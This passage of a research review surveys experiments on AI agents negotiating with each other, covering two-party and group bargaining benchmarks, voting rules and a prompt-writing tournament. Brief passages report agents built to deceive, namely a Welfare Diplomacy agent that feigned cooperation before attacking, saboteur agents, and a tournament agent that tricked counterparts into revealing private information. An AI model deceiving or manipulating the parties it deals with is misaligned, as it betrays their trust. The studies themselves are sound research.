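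Liang and Xu conclude that greater capability does not win a model a larger share when its opponent comes from a different provider. They show that flagships from different companies bargain in different styles, but they had no independent ranking of the three models' capability and did not pair one company's small model with another's flagship. A large enough gap in capability might still outweigh style.

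An owner can also change its agent's share without changing the model. In self-play, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% when the buyer was very impatient and 71% when the seller was. Rational negotiators would have divided the surplus more unevenly, giving the buyer 13% in the first case and 91% in the second. Allowing only numerical offers, with no written messages, raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while joint surplus across all models fell by less than 3 points.

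### Knowing the other side's priorities

Liang and Xu gave both agents the profit formulas for both sides, so a buyer that knows its own demand can calculate the best quantity without asking the seller anything. Their results are therefore better evidence that the agents can calculate than that they can discover what the other side wants, which logrolling usually requires.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tests whether agents can use such information once they have it. Researchers at Salesforce had two agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. They drew each agent's priorities at random and scored its result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract). Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model from 2025. In some conditions, one or both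 agents received a list that sorted the other side's priorities into critical, important and flexible. They ran 100 trials per condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

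The sum of the scores rose by only 0.052 when both sides knew each other's priorities. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but an agent that used the buyer's priorities well should have gained. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a different developer, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and the seller gained nothing.

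The agents had understood the lists. The researchers used a language model to compare the beliefs in each agent's private reasoning with the other side's five main priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate. Before the first offer, one buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in value.

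To find out where the agents failed to use this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. Their concession measure adds up how far the new offer moves towards what the agent believes the other side wants. Their own-gain measure averages how far the offer moves in the agent's favor on its own top priorities. Suppose a seller that cares mainly about price believes that the buyer wants early delivery. If it moves delivery from 30 days to 20 and raises the price from $34,000 to $36,000, both measures are positive. If it speeds up delivery and leaves the price alone, only the concession measure is positive.

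When agents conceded, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities seem to have used that knowledge mainly to decide what to concede.

The own-gain measure is strict. It counts a concession as unrewarded even if the other side makes one in return in its next offer, and it counts a price cut against the agent even if both sides care most about price. However, the final contracts also suggest that sellers made concessions without getting a higher price in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. On average, the prices for sellers who gave way on the model or the interior were within $1,000 of those for sellers who got their way.

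The prompts also told the agents to trade by giving up flexible items to win critical ones, and told informed agents never to give away for free what the other side valued. The prompts stressed that reaching a deal was important, which may have encouraged concessions. Some of the sellers' weakness may be typical of Alibaba's models, since Liang and Xu's Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 9% of the surplus in self-play. But DeepSeek-R1 sellers also conceded without getting enough back, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

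### The first price and the missing trade

In the 123 trials where the car was a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. With ten terms to negotiate, this anchoring can reduce the total value of the deal as well as shift value from one side to the other. A seller who cares a lot about price and a buyer who cares more about the warranty should settle on a higher price and a better warranty, but they cannot make that trade if the price stays near an arbitrary opening number.

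The researchers then tried to force the agents to trade by making them name something to concede and something to demand before each offer, and combine the two into one package. This did not make the contracts more efficient. Among informed agents, the average distance from the Pareto frontier was 0.053 without this requirement and 0.058 with it, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though that increase could be due to chance.

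Agents can make reasonable offers without getting closer to a deal. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, which undid the trade the buyer had proposed. To make progress, one of them would have had to build on the other's offer and remember which terms they had already settled.

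These experiments cover two models of roughly the same generation, so they cannot show whether the problem shrinks with capability. Claude Opus 4.7 did benefit from learning about the other side in the price negotiations of TERMS-Bench, where an agent can aim for a single number, the worst price the other side will accept. A list of the other side's priorities is harder to use, because the agent still has to design a trade and carry it through several rounds.

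### How often agents reach the Pareto frontier

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, left the agents to discover each other's priorities. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The agents agree on a price and on terms such as lease length, return policy or delivery speed. Each agent knows how much money each term is worth to itself, but not to the other agent.

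As in Liang and Xu's contracts, the price cancels out of the joint surplus, which depends on the other terms. Suppose each extra month of a lease is worth $40 to the landlord and costs the tenant $15 in lost flexibility. Each month then adds $25 to the joint surplus, so the best contract has the longest lease allowed, with a lower rent to compensate the tenant. If the lease can run from 6 to 18 months and they compromise on 12, they lose $150 of joint surplus.

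Agents agreed easily but missed many such trades. Depending on the model, the average agreed contract captured between 57% and 67% of the largest possible joint surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also counted the contracts that were both close to the frontier and fairly even, meaning that neither side got less than roughly 28% of the surplus. These made up at most 8.9% of any model's agreements and 8.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so most of Sonnet's efficient contracts were lopsided.

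When failures count as zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, captured 54% of the possible surplus, and InternVL3-38B, a smaller model that anyone can download, captured 29%. Both figures are lower than the averages for completed contracts, and the gap suggests that about a fifth of Gemini's negotiations and half of InternVL3's ended without a deal or left one side worse off than no deal. Running out of time explains less than 1% and about 8% respectively. The agents may therefore have had as much trouble staying within their own limits as finding trades.

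Liu and colleagues' main score, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro got 42.3 out of 100, is harder to interpret because it combines efficiency and evenness. It is based on the product of the two sides' gains, so a contract that splits the whole surplus 80 to 20 gets the same credit for quality as one that splits 80% of it equally. Each model also played both sides, so the benchmark does not show which model would win a larger share against another.

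The agents' instructions may have made trades harder to find. Before each message, the agents had to write down an estimate of the other side's reservation price and tactics, but not which terms the other side valued most. The exercise still helped a little. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the score of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B in tasks with one buyer and one seller fell from 30.9 to 27.4.

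### Creating value and winning it from others

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business school exercises, measures joint gains in self-play and shares in contests between models. For joint gains, it uses a job negotiation with several terms and private preferences, and compares the models with 23 pairs of business school students, who captured 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. It also tests the models with extra prompting steps that track the other side's apparent preferences and plan each round. The table shows some of the results.

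| Negotiators | Joint surplus captured | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The strongest models did better than the students, but among the rest, general capability did not reliably predict performance. Claude Opus 4.5, a flagship model, created about as much value as the older GPT-4.1 and significantly less than the students. GPT-5 did slightly better than its successor, but each model negotiated only 20 times, so this difference could be due to chance.

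Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in contests against other models. When Zhu and colleagues ranked models by the share of the surplus they won in two other scenarios with several terms, it was in the leading group. This suggests that a model can be good at winning a large share of the surplus but mediocre at enlarging it, although the different scenarios might also explain the results. GPT-5 was strong at both and also clearly led the ranking in a negotiation over price alone.

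The extra prompting steps helped the weaker models most, while the Salesforce researchers' trade plan had helped none of the models. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' agents kept a running record from round to round of what the other side seemed to want, whereas the trade plan asked for a new exchange at every turn. If so, agents are weak at logrolling partly because they keep poor track of the other side's preferences, which an owner can fix without a better model.

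Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept 13. They dropped those that could not reliably walk away from a hopeless negotiation or complete a valid contract in the job exercise. Their results therefore cover only models that can already negotiate, and leave out the blunders that made up most of the gap between Liang and Xu's lowest and middle tiers.

### Why the efficiency figures differ

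Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, while Liu and colleagues' agents reached the frontier in at most about a fifth of their agreements. Part of the difference comes from how the results are measured, since an agreement that captures 90% of the surplus can raise the average but still misses the frontier. In Liang and Xu's data, only 59.5% of the orders with high demand and 70.5% of those with low demand were within 5% of the best quantity.

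Small mistakes also matter less in Liang and Xu's contracts than in AgenticPay. There, a buyer with high demand who orders 74 units instead of 80 wastes less than 2% of the joint surplus, because the last few units are almost as likely to remain unsold as to sell. In AgenticPay, each step away from the best lease length or delivery time reduces the joint surplus by the same amount, and the best choice is always at one end of the allowed range. An agent that tends to settle on middle values will get close to the best result in Liang and Xu's contracts once the buyer has revealed its demand, but can lose half of what a term could add in AgenticPay.

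The agents also differed in what they knew. Liang and Xu's buyers needed only a formula and their own demand, while AgenticPay's agents had to work out several hidden priorities from the other side's offers. The Salesforce researchers changed only the information and kept the contract the same. The agents' contracts lay 0.084 from the Pareto frontier on average when they weren't told each other's priorities and 0.053 when they were. Disclosure removed a little over a third of the distance, and the rest remained even though the agents knew what the other side wanted.

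## Negotiations among three or more AI agents

In a negotiation between two agents, each has a veto, because a deal needs both to agree. A larger group has to set a rule for how many of its members must agree. That rule affects how often the talks fail and which members a deal leaves worse off.

### Vetoes, coalitions and holdouts

Suppose each party accepts a reasonable proposal nine times in ten, whatever the others do. Two parties then agree 81% of the time. Six parties reach a deal 53% of the time if all must agree, and 89% of the time if any five are enough. Under a unanimity rule, a small chance that each party refuses therefore becomes a large chance that the deal fails. The rule also gives each party a reason to hold out, refusing a deal it would gain from in the hope of a larger share. If holding out prevents a deal, everyone loses what they would have gained.

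Majority rule prevents a single holdout from blocking a deal, but it lets a coalition pass one that leaves the others worse off. Three partners who vote on how to divide $90 can take $30 each, or two of them can take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reviews experiments with people on such votes. In one of them, by Miller, Montero and Vanberg, proposers more often left out the party that would get the most if the talks failed, presumably because it would have demanded the largest share for its vote. A good alternative to the deal, which strengthens a negotiator facing one opponent, can therefore get that negotiator excluded in a group.

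### The scoreable games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a classroom exercise into the first widely used test of group negotiation between language models. In one version, a company that wants to build a coastal sports zone in Scotland has to settle five issues with the ministry that would fund the project, a union, an environmental group, neighboring cities and the local governor. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

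Every party has a secret score for each option, up to a total of 100 points, and a minimum total it will accept. The company gets 35 points for a £2 billion grant, 29 for £1.5 billion and none for no grant. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto. By the researchers' count, 55 of the 720 deals qualify and 12 satisfy all six parties. The agents speak in turn for 24 rounds, and the company then names the final deal.

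Groups of GPT-4 agents reached an acceptable deal in 81% of games, compared with 20% for groups of GPT-3.5 agents. Deals that satisfied all six parties were rarer, at 33% and 8%. Much of the gap came from arithmetic errors. Among the GPT-3.5 agents' proposals, 19% fell below the proposing agent's own minimum, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. One weak member could hurt the whole group. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played the other parties, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%.

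The researchers also removed parties while keeping the story and the scores the same. Three GPT-4 agents found a deal that suited them all in 90% of games, four in 81%, five in 66% and six in 33%. GPT-3.5 agents did so in 35% of games with three parties and 8% with six. GPT-4 did better at every group size, but six GPT-4 agents did no better than three GPT-3.5 agents.

These figures depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4's success rate was 81% with the best of several prompts, which included instructions to think about the other parties' preferences and plan ahead. With added instructions to score earlier deals and draft three candidate deals, the success rate dropped to 15%, because the agents tended to pick whichever deal scored highest for themselves.

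### What the games measure

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the base game with newer models, ten times each. Bigger and newer models generally did better, and the smallest often produced output that the software could not read. Meta's Llama 3.3 succeeded in 70% of games and the equally large Llama 3.0 in 40%, but with ten games per model, that gap could be chance.

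Their more important finding is that the company's agent can often succeed without negotiating. The software counts a party as accepting any deal that meets its minimum, without a vote, so the other five agents can affect the result only by influencing the company's final proposal. García and colleagues therefore let the company's agent write a deal without talking to anyone. GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of ten such games, compared with eight of ten after a full negotiation. The public description already includes much useful information, for example that neighboring cities will want compensation. With a longer prompt, however, the lone agent succeeded in three of ten games and the group in seven, so talking may sometimes help.

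García and colleagues also corrected the count of acceptable deals to 77 and found that 62 of them lie on the Pareto frontier. They concluded that the game becomes almost zero-sum once the parties reach an acceptable deal, but this overstates the case. The average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points across the acceptable deals, so some create far more joint surplus than others, as in the contract over X and Y. The benchmark gives all acceptable deals equal credit, so it measures whether a group reaches an acceptable deal and not the quality of that deal.

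A second re-examination, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found the base game close to solved. Two open models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 90% and 95% of 20 games, and satisfied all six parties in 65% and 55% respectively. GPT-4o succeeded in 75% and satisfied all six parties in 10%.

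But the benchmark ranked models inconsistently. Mistral-Small had a higher success rate than GPT-4o mini in the base game (80% to 55%) but a lower one in another game with the same structure (0% to 55%). Across 16 versions of the prompt, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80% to 95%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the games cannot be used to compare negotiating skill objectively.

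They also tested a program in which each party in turn changes the current deal, one issue at a time, until the deal meets that party's minimum. The program reached a deal that satisfied all six parties in 47% of base games, more often than GPT-4 did. So a mechanical procedure could find many of the unanimous deals that the older language models missed.

### Greedy instructions

In both the original study and the 2026 one, some agents had instructions to maximize their own score while still aiming for a deal. The table shows how often the groups reached an acceptable deal. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

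| Instructions | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties compromise | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| The environmental group is greedy | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| The company is greedy | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| All parties are greedy | 50% | 15% | 26% |

When every party was greedy, the two stronger models' success fell sharply while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, possibly because the stronger models carry out the instruction better. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that a greedy Qwen agent finished about 25 points ahead of the group's average and a greedy GPT-4o mini agent about 13. Abdelnabi and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3.5 agents told to sabotage the talks failed to make proposals that would do so.

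If this explanation is right, more capable agents fail to reach a deal less often when they want to compromise and more often when they all want to win, as in the game of hard and soft bargaining. The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from about 20 games and only three models were tested. A single greedy party also did not always lead to fewer deals, as two of the models reached more agreements when the environmental group was greedy.

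### Compromises that never reached a vote

The scoreable games cannot show how agents use a veto, because the software votes for them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), agents cast the votes themselves. Three agents each represented a group with its own payoffs. One chose a single final offer, all three voted on it, and if it failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

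Ali first compared voting rules with GPT-4.1 in all three roles. In 12 games, the parties' interests conflicted, but exactly one plan would have benefited everyone. Ali ran each game twice under each rule, once with the other agents' messages and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one party worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the weakest party, but in the other 22 cases the parties missed a deal that all three should have wanted.

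A larger experiment looked for the cause. Ali used Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in 60 new games under unanimity, each with four plans. Before the offer, the party that stood to lose from the proposer's favorite plan could publicly request another one. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second party | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
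| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Never mentioned | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The second party voted against the offer, and everyone received the fallback. A record of the votes alone would make the second party look like a holdout, although it had asked for a plan that helped all three. The proposer ended with 41 when it could probably have had 57. The rejected offer also had the largest total. If the parties could have paid each other, the proposer could have covered the second party's loss of 9 points, and all three would have gained.

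The same failure occurred in 54 of the 60 games, even though the party at risk asked for a mutually beneficial plan every time and the proposer saw that request, all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. When Ali replayed the games and added only a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31. Across both versions, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the losing party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it.

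The failure therefore lay with the proposers, who did not work out from the payoffs how the others would vote. Even the improved result is modest, because two of the four plans helped everyone. A proposer choosing at random would have offered one of those two plans half the time, and a proposer that always granted the request would have offered one in every game.

Sixty games are enough to show that the count helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 19 to 59 percentage points. The comparison of voting rules rests on only 12 games with conflict. In each experiment, one model played every role, the payoffs were public and the proposer had one chance, so a rejected offer could not lead to a better one. Ali did not compare stronger and weaker models, and the Qwen model had already passed a test of basic payoff comparisons and voting. It is unknown whether a flagship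 model would make the same mistake.

### A game that rewards joint welfare

*Welfare Diplomacy* changes the rules of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which armies fight over supply centers. In the ordinary game, the first player to hold 18 centers wins and the others lose. In the new version, each player earns points every year equal to its centers minus its military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. For example, a player with six centers and two units earns four points that year. All the players can score well by disarming, as long as nobody invades.

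For a simplified version of the game, *Welfare Diplomacy* proves that the players can all disarm in the first year without anyone gaining by cheating, because the others would rearm and punish the cheat. Waiting until the last year to disarm is safer but earns everyone less. To reach the best outcome, players must therefore be able to deter cheating as well as be willing to disarm.

The researchers had groups of identical models play five games each. GPT-4 achieved the highest joint welfare, followed by Claude 2.0. Both did better than the smaller models from the same developers, some of which did no better than a player moving at random. The researchers suspected that cooperation improves with scale but did not claim this, because the weaker models had trouble playing the game at all.

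The high scores were also fragile. The researchers replaced one player with an agent that cooperated until the others had disarmed, then used a program trained for ordinary Diplomacy to attack them. This single agent profited at the others' expense, and the language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after the attacks began.

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with current models. Later researchers have mostly used the game for other purposes. Transcripts in *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, show agents agreeing on non-aggression pacts and disbanding units. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses the game to test translation software, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the players.

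### Whether capability reduces impasse in groups

Pairs of capable agents now nearly always reach a deal, but the deal may be poor. The 160 pairs in *Mind or Message?* (2026) agreed 96% of the time, and under 1% of their deals were on the Pareto frontier. For groups, the evidence indicates only that capability removes failures caused by miscalculation, not that it reliably gets the group to commit to a deal. Even a strong model may do worse when more parties join. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower in markets with several buyers and sellers than in two-party talks.

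*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on miscalculation. Five parties negotiated over five issues, and a deal needed four votes, but one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. If the saboteur voted no, any other refusal blocked the deal. The researchers ran two models with and without reasoning. The last column of the table shows the share of games that ended in a deal meeting the minimum of every party that accepted it.

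| Model | Reasoning | Games with a deal | Deals below an accepting party's minimum | Games with a sound deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% | 42% |

Reasoning lowered both models' deal rates but prevented many individually irrational deals. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini reached many more sound deals, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained little because its agents mostly replaced bad deals with no deal. Over repeated games, agents learned to identify the saboteur, but agreement did not rise significantly until the researchers told them how to use that knowledge. It then rose by up to 23 percentage points.

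In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation, and an authority would decide whatever they left open. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Without a structured record of the talks, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. Turning on reasoning, which three of the models offer, did not lead to agreement in any of 135 attempts. DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 93% of the runs of one scenario but never reached an agreement.

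Andric then had the agents keep short private notes on the concessions each side had made and the issues still open. Gemini's agents reached agreement in 43 of 45 negotiations, DeepSeek's in 41 and GPT-4.1's in 32. Giving agents the same notes already written did not help, so they seem to have benefited from writing the notes themselves. Without notes, the agents saw only the last five turns, about one from each party.

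These failures may not all be impasses. The parties had no point scores, so Andric could not check whether a deal would have left them better off, and they lost nothing by letting the authority decide. But simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies agreed in most runs under the same rules. GPT-4.1 with notes also agreed far more often than the newer GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned up, so how an owner sets up an agent matters at least as much here as the choice of model.

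## Tournaments among prompts and strategies

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent similar instructions and varied the model. In a tournament among prompts, every agent instead runs on the same model, and each competitor writes its own instructions. Other tournaments pit language models against conventional programs. Both designs show which style of bargaining does well against a given set of opponents, but little about what greater general capability adds.

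The winning style also depends on who else takes part. In the game of hard and soft bargaining, suppose a hard negotiator gets 70 from a soft one. If 80% of the competitors bargain soft, a hard negotiator averages 56 and a soft one 46. If only half bargain soft, the soft negotiator does better, averaging 40 to the hard one's 35.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that researchers at MIT held in February 2025, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. About 31% of them reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. The researchers modeled the tournament on Robert Axelrod's contests around 1980, in which experts submitted programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. "Nice" programs did best in those contests.

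Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that closed only about half of its possible deals in TERMS-Bench. The researchers chose it because it was cheap and followed long instructions closely. They told each agent to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to base its behavior only on the competitor's text.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. After seeing their results, the competitors could revise their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the sale of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, so each played 392 negotiations per task. The two rounds totaled 180,098 negotiations.

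The buyer of the chair could get a similar one from a store for $120, and the seller could sell the chair to the store for $40, so the joint surplus was $80. Each of the two contracts covered several issues that the sides ranked differently, which made logrolling possible. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points from the terms and got 500 if the talks failed.

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on their own gains, the joint total in the contract tasks, the number of messages they needed and the impression they left on the other side. To measure that impression, they had the other agent fill in a questionnaire designed for people, about fairness, the relationship and satisfaction with the outcome. To see whether an AI agent's answers resemble a person's, they had one read transcripts from a separate study, in which people had negotiated with other people or with an AI, and answer the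 questionnaire from a participant's point of view. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the participants' own, so they are only a rough substitute for human opinion.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example with an ambitious opening offer. An agent could score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get a better deal. "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by any means, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and those ratings agreed well with the model's.

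### What warmth and dominance earned

Vaccaro and colleagues used regressions to estimate how an agent's gains changed with its warmth when its dominance was held constant, and with its dominance when its warmth was held constant. The table applies their estimates to two agents whose scores differ by 50 points. Figures in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Warmth: all negotiations | Warmth: completed deals only | Dominance: all negotiations | Dominance: completed deals only |
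|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Chair | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

Warm agents gained more overall in all four tasks because they reached more deals, although in three of the tasks they earned less per completed deal. In the rental task, 50 extra points of warmth raised the two sides' average combined total by about 520 points. A completed rental deal was worth about 4,500 points more than an impasse, so the increase corresponds to about 12 more deals in every 100 negotiations.

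Dominant agents earned more from completed chair sales and employment contracts. The extra $4 they earned on the chair was 5% of the joint surplus and came from the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents lost part of this advantage by causing impasses, but their regressions support this only weakly. In the three final tasks, dominance had no clear relation to the chance of a deal. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in impasse more often.

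Some extremely dominant agents lost deals. In one chair negotiation, the selling agent, The Art of the Deal, opened at $150 and came down to $140. The buyer offered $120, which would have given the seller the entire $80 surplus. The seller called the offer laughable and held out for $140, so the buyer left to shop at the store. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal.

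The contract tasks offer less evidence about logrolling than their design suggests, because almost every pair that agreed created nearly the same joint value in each task. Completed employment contracts were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of 87, and rental contracts were worth about 5,500, with a standard deviation of 264. Either the tasks left little room for better trades or nearly all the agents found about the same ones.

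The competition's measure of value creation was thus mostly a count of deals. Agents' average joint totals in the employment task ranged from 2,457 to 3,772 points, which Vaccaro and colleagues present as a sign of how much integrative skill matters. But deal rates, which ranged from 44% to 84%, can alone account for nearly all of that range. If a deal is worth 4,290 points and an impasse 1,000, an agent that closes 44% of its negotiations averages about 2,450 points, and one that closes 84% averages about 3,760.

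Warmth also helped an agent's counterpart more than the agent itself. In a regression that included both agents' styles, 50 extra points of warmth in the rental task raised an agent's own result by about 228 points and its counterpart's by about 325. The counterpart gained more in the other three tasks too. Barry and Friedman's students showed a similar pattern in the mall negotiation, where the developer's ability mainly helped the store.

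### The problem with comparing only completed deals

Warm agents earned less per completed deal, but they were not necessarily worse at claiming value, because they may also have closed more deals with tough counterparts. Suppose two agents each negotiate over $80 with 100 counterparts, 60 easygoing and 40 tough. Easygoing counterparts leave either agent $40, and tough ones leave either agent $20. A cold agent closes deals with only the 60 easygoing counterparts, so it averages $40 per deal. A warm agent closes the same 60 deals and 30 more with tough counterparts, so it averages about $33.

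The warm agent did as well as the cold one in every deal that both closed, and it collected $3,000 in total, compared with the cold agent's $2,400. Its average per closed deal is lower only because it also closed less profitable deals that the cold agent lost. Dominant agents may look better than they are for the same reason, if the deals they fail to close are the ones that would have paid least.

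The results for all negotiations avoid this problem because every agent met the same opponents and an impasse counted at its actual value. Comparing two agents only on the opponents with which both reached a deal would measure their skill at claiming value more fairly. The tournament's design would allow this, but the published regressions compare all completed deals.

Even the results for all negotiations do not prove that warmth caused the higher gains. The competitors wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote friendly ones may also have written better ones in other respects. Some cold agents had little strategy. One called "Loser", which scored 0 on both traits, had a single line of instructions telling it to be the worst negotiator possible. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations. A stronger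 test would change only the tone of a single set of instructions.

### How much depends on a weak model

The published transcripts contain mistakes that a better model might not make. "Mr. Nice Guy", a very warm agent, asked $100 for the chair. The buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and proposed a price closer to $120. The seller could have raised its price, but it dropped to $90 and later sold for $80.

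Therapist 2.0 made a more profitable deal at a buyer's expense. It opened at $150 and sold the chair for $126, with a small cushion as a bonus, to a buyer that could have paid $120 at the store. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to the buyer, the buyer would have done better at the store. MIT Sloan presents Therapist 2.0 as an example of warmth combined with dominance. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that combining the two traits had any benefit beyond their separate effects.

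GPT-4o-mini's agents also failed to agree in 25% to 37% of negotiations, depending on the task. If an agent reaches a deal in only two thirds of its negotiations, a style that keeps the other side talking can be very valuable. Newer models that nearly always agree, as they did in TERMS-Bench, have much less to gain from such a style, and dominance did at least as well as warmth in dividing the surplus. However, TERMS-Bench used a programmed counterpart that seldom walked away, so newer models might still abandon talks with a hostile agent. Nobody has yet repeated the MIT tournament with newer models.

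Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. As in most of the experiments with people, all the encounters were one-time, which favors harsh agents.

The 157 competitors who took part in both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing the preliminary results, even though warmer agents had done better in that round and more dominant ones had not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain this. Companies that write their own agents' instructions could make the same mistake.

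The overall winner, "NegoMate", was instructed to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep this analysis private. It did not rely mainly on tone. It ranked first in points earned in the contract tasks, second in the impression it left and third in joint value. It averaged about 2,171 points, compared with 1,767 for all agents. An even split of the highest average joint total for any agent would give 2,155 points, so NegoMate's lead probably came mostly from reaching more deals and only slightly from taking a larger share.

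In effect, these instructions made GPT-4o-mini reason before it answered. NegoMate's success fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models make fewer costly errors, although it was only one agent among 197 and its instructions covered much more than reasoning. Another agent tricked its counterparts into revealing private information, which put it second in value claimed, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

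### Which agents would remain in use

A ranking by average result can reward an agent for beating weak opponents that nobody would continue to use. One way to avoid this is to treat the choice of agent as a game of its own. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, with agents that divide a set of items they value differently. They tested nine variants of language models, a program trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and programs with fixed rules.

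The researchers estimated each agent's payoff against each of the others and treated these payoffs as a new game in which each owner picks an agent. They then looked for equilibria, which are mixtures of agents that give no owner a reason to switch agents, like the mix of hard and soft bargainers in the earlier game. These mixtures do not depend on the proportions of agents entered in the tournament.

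Smithline and colleagues judged the agents in this setting by how much an owner could gain by switching to another agent, by the total value the two sides obtained, and by whether either side would have preferred the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness, and they were also the hardest to exploit. The more cooperative models therefore did best, and cooperating did not make them easier to exploit.

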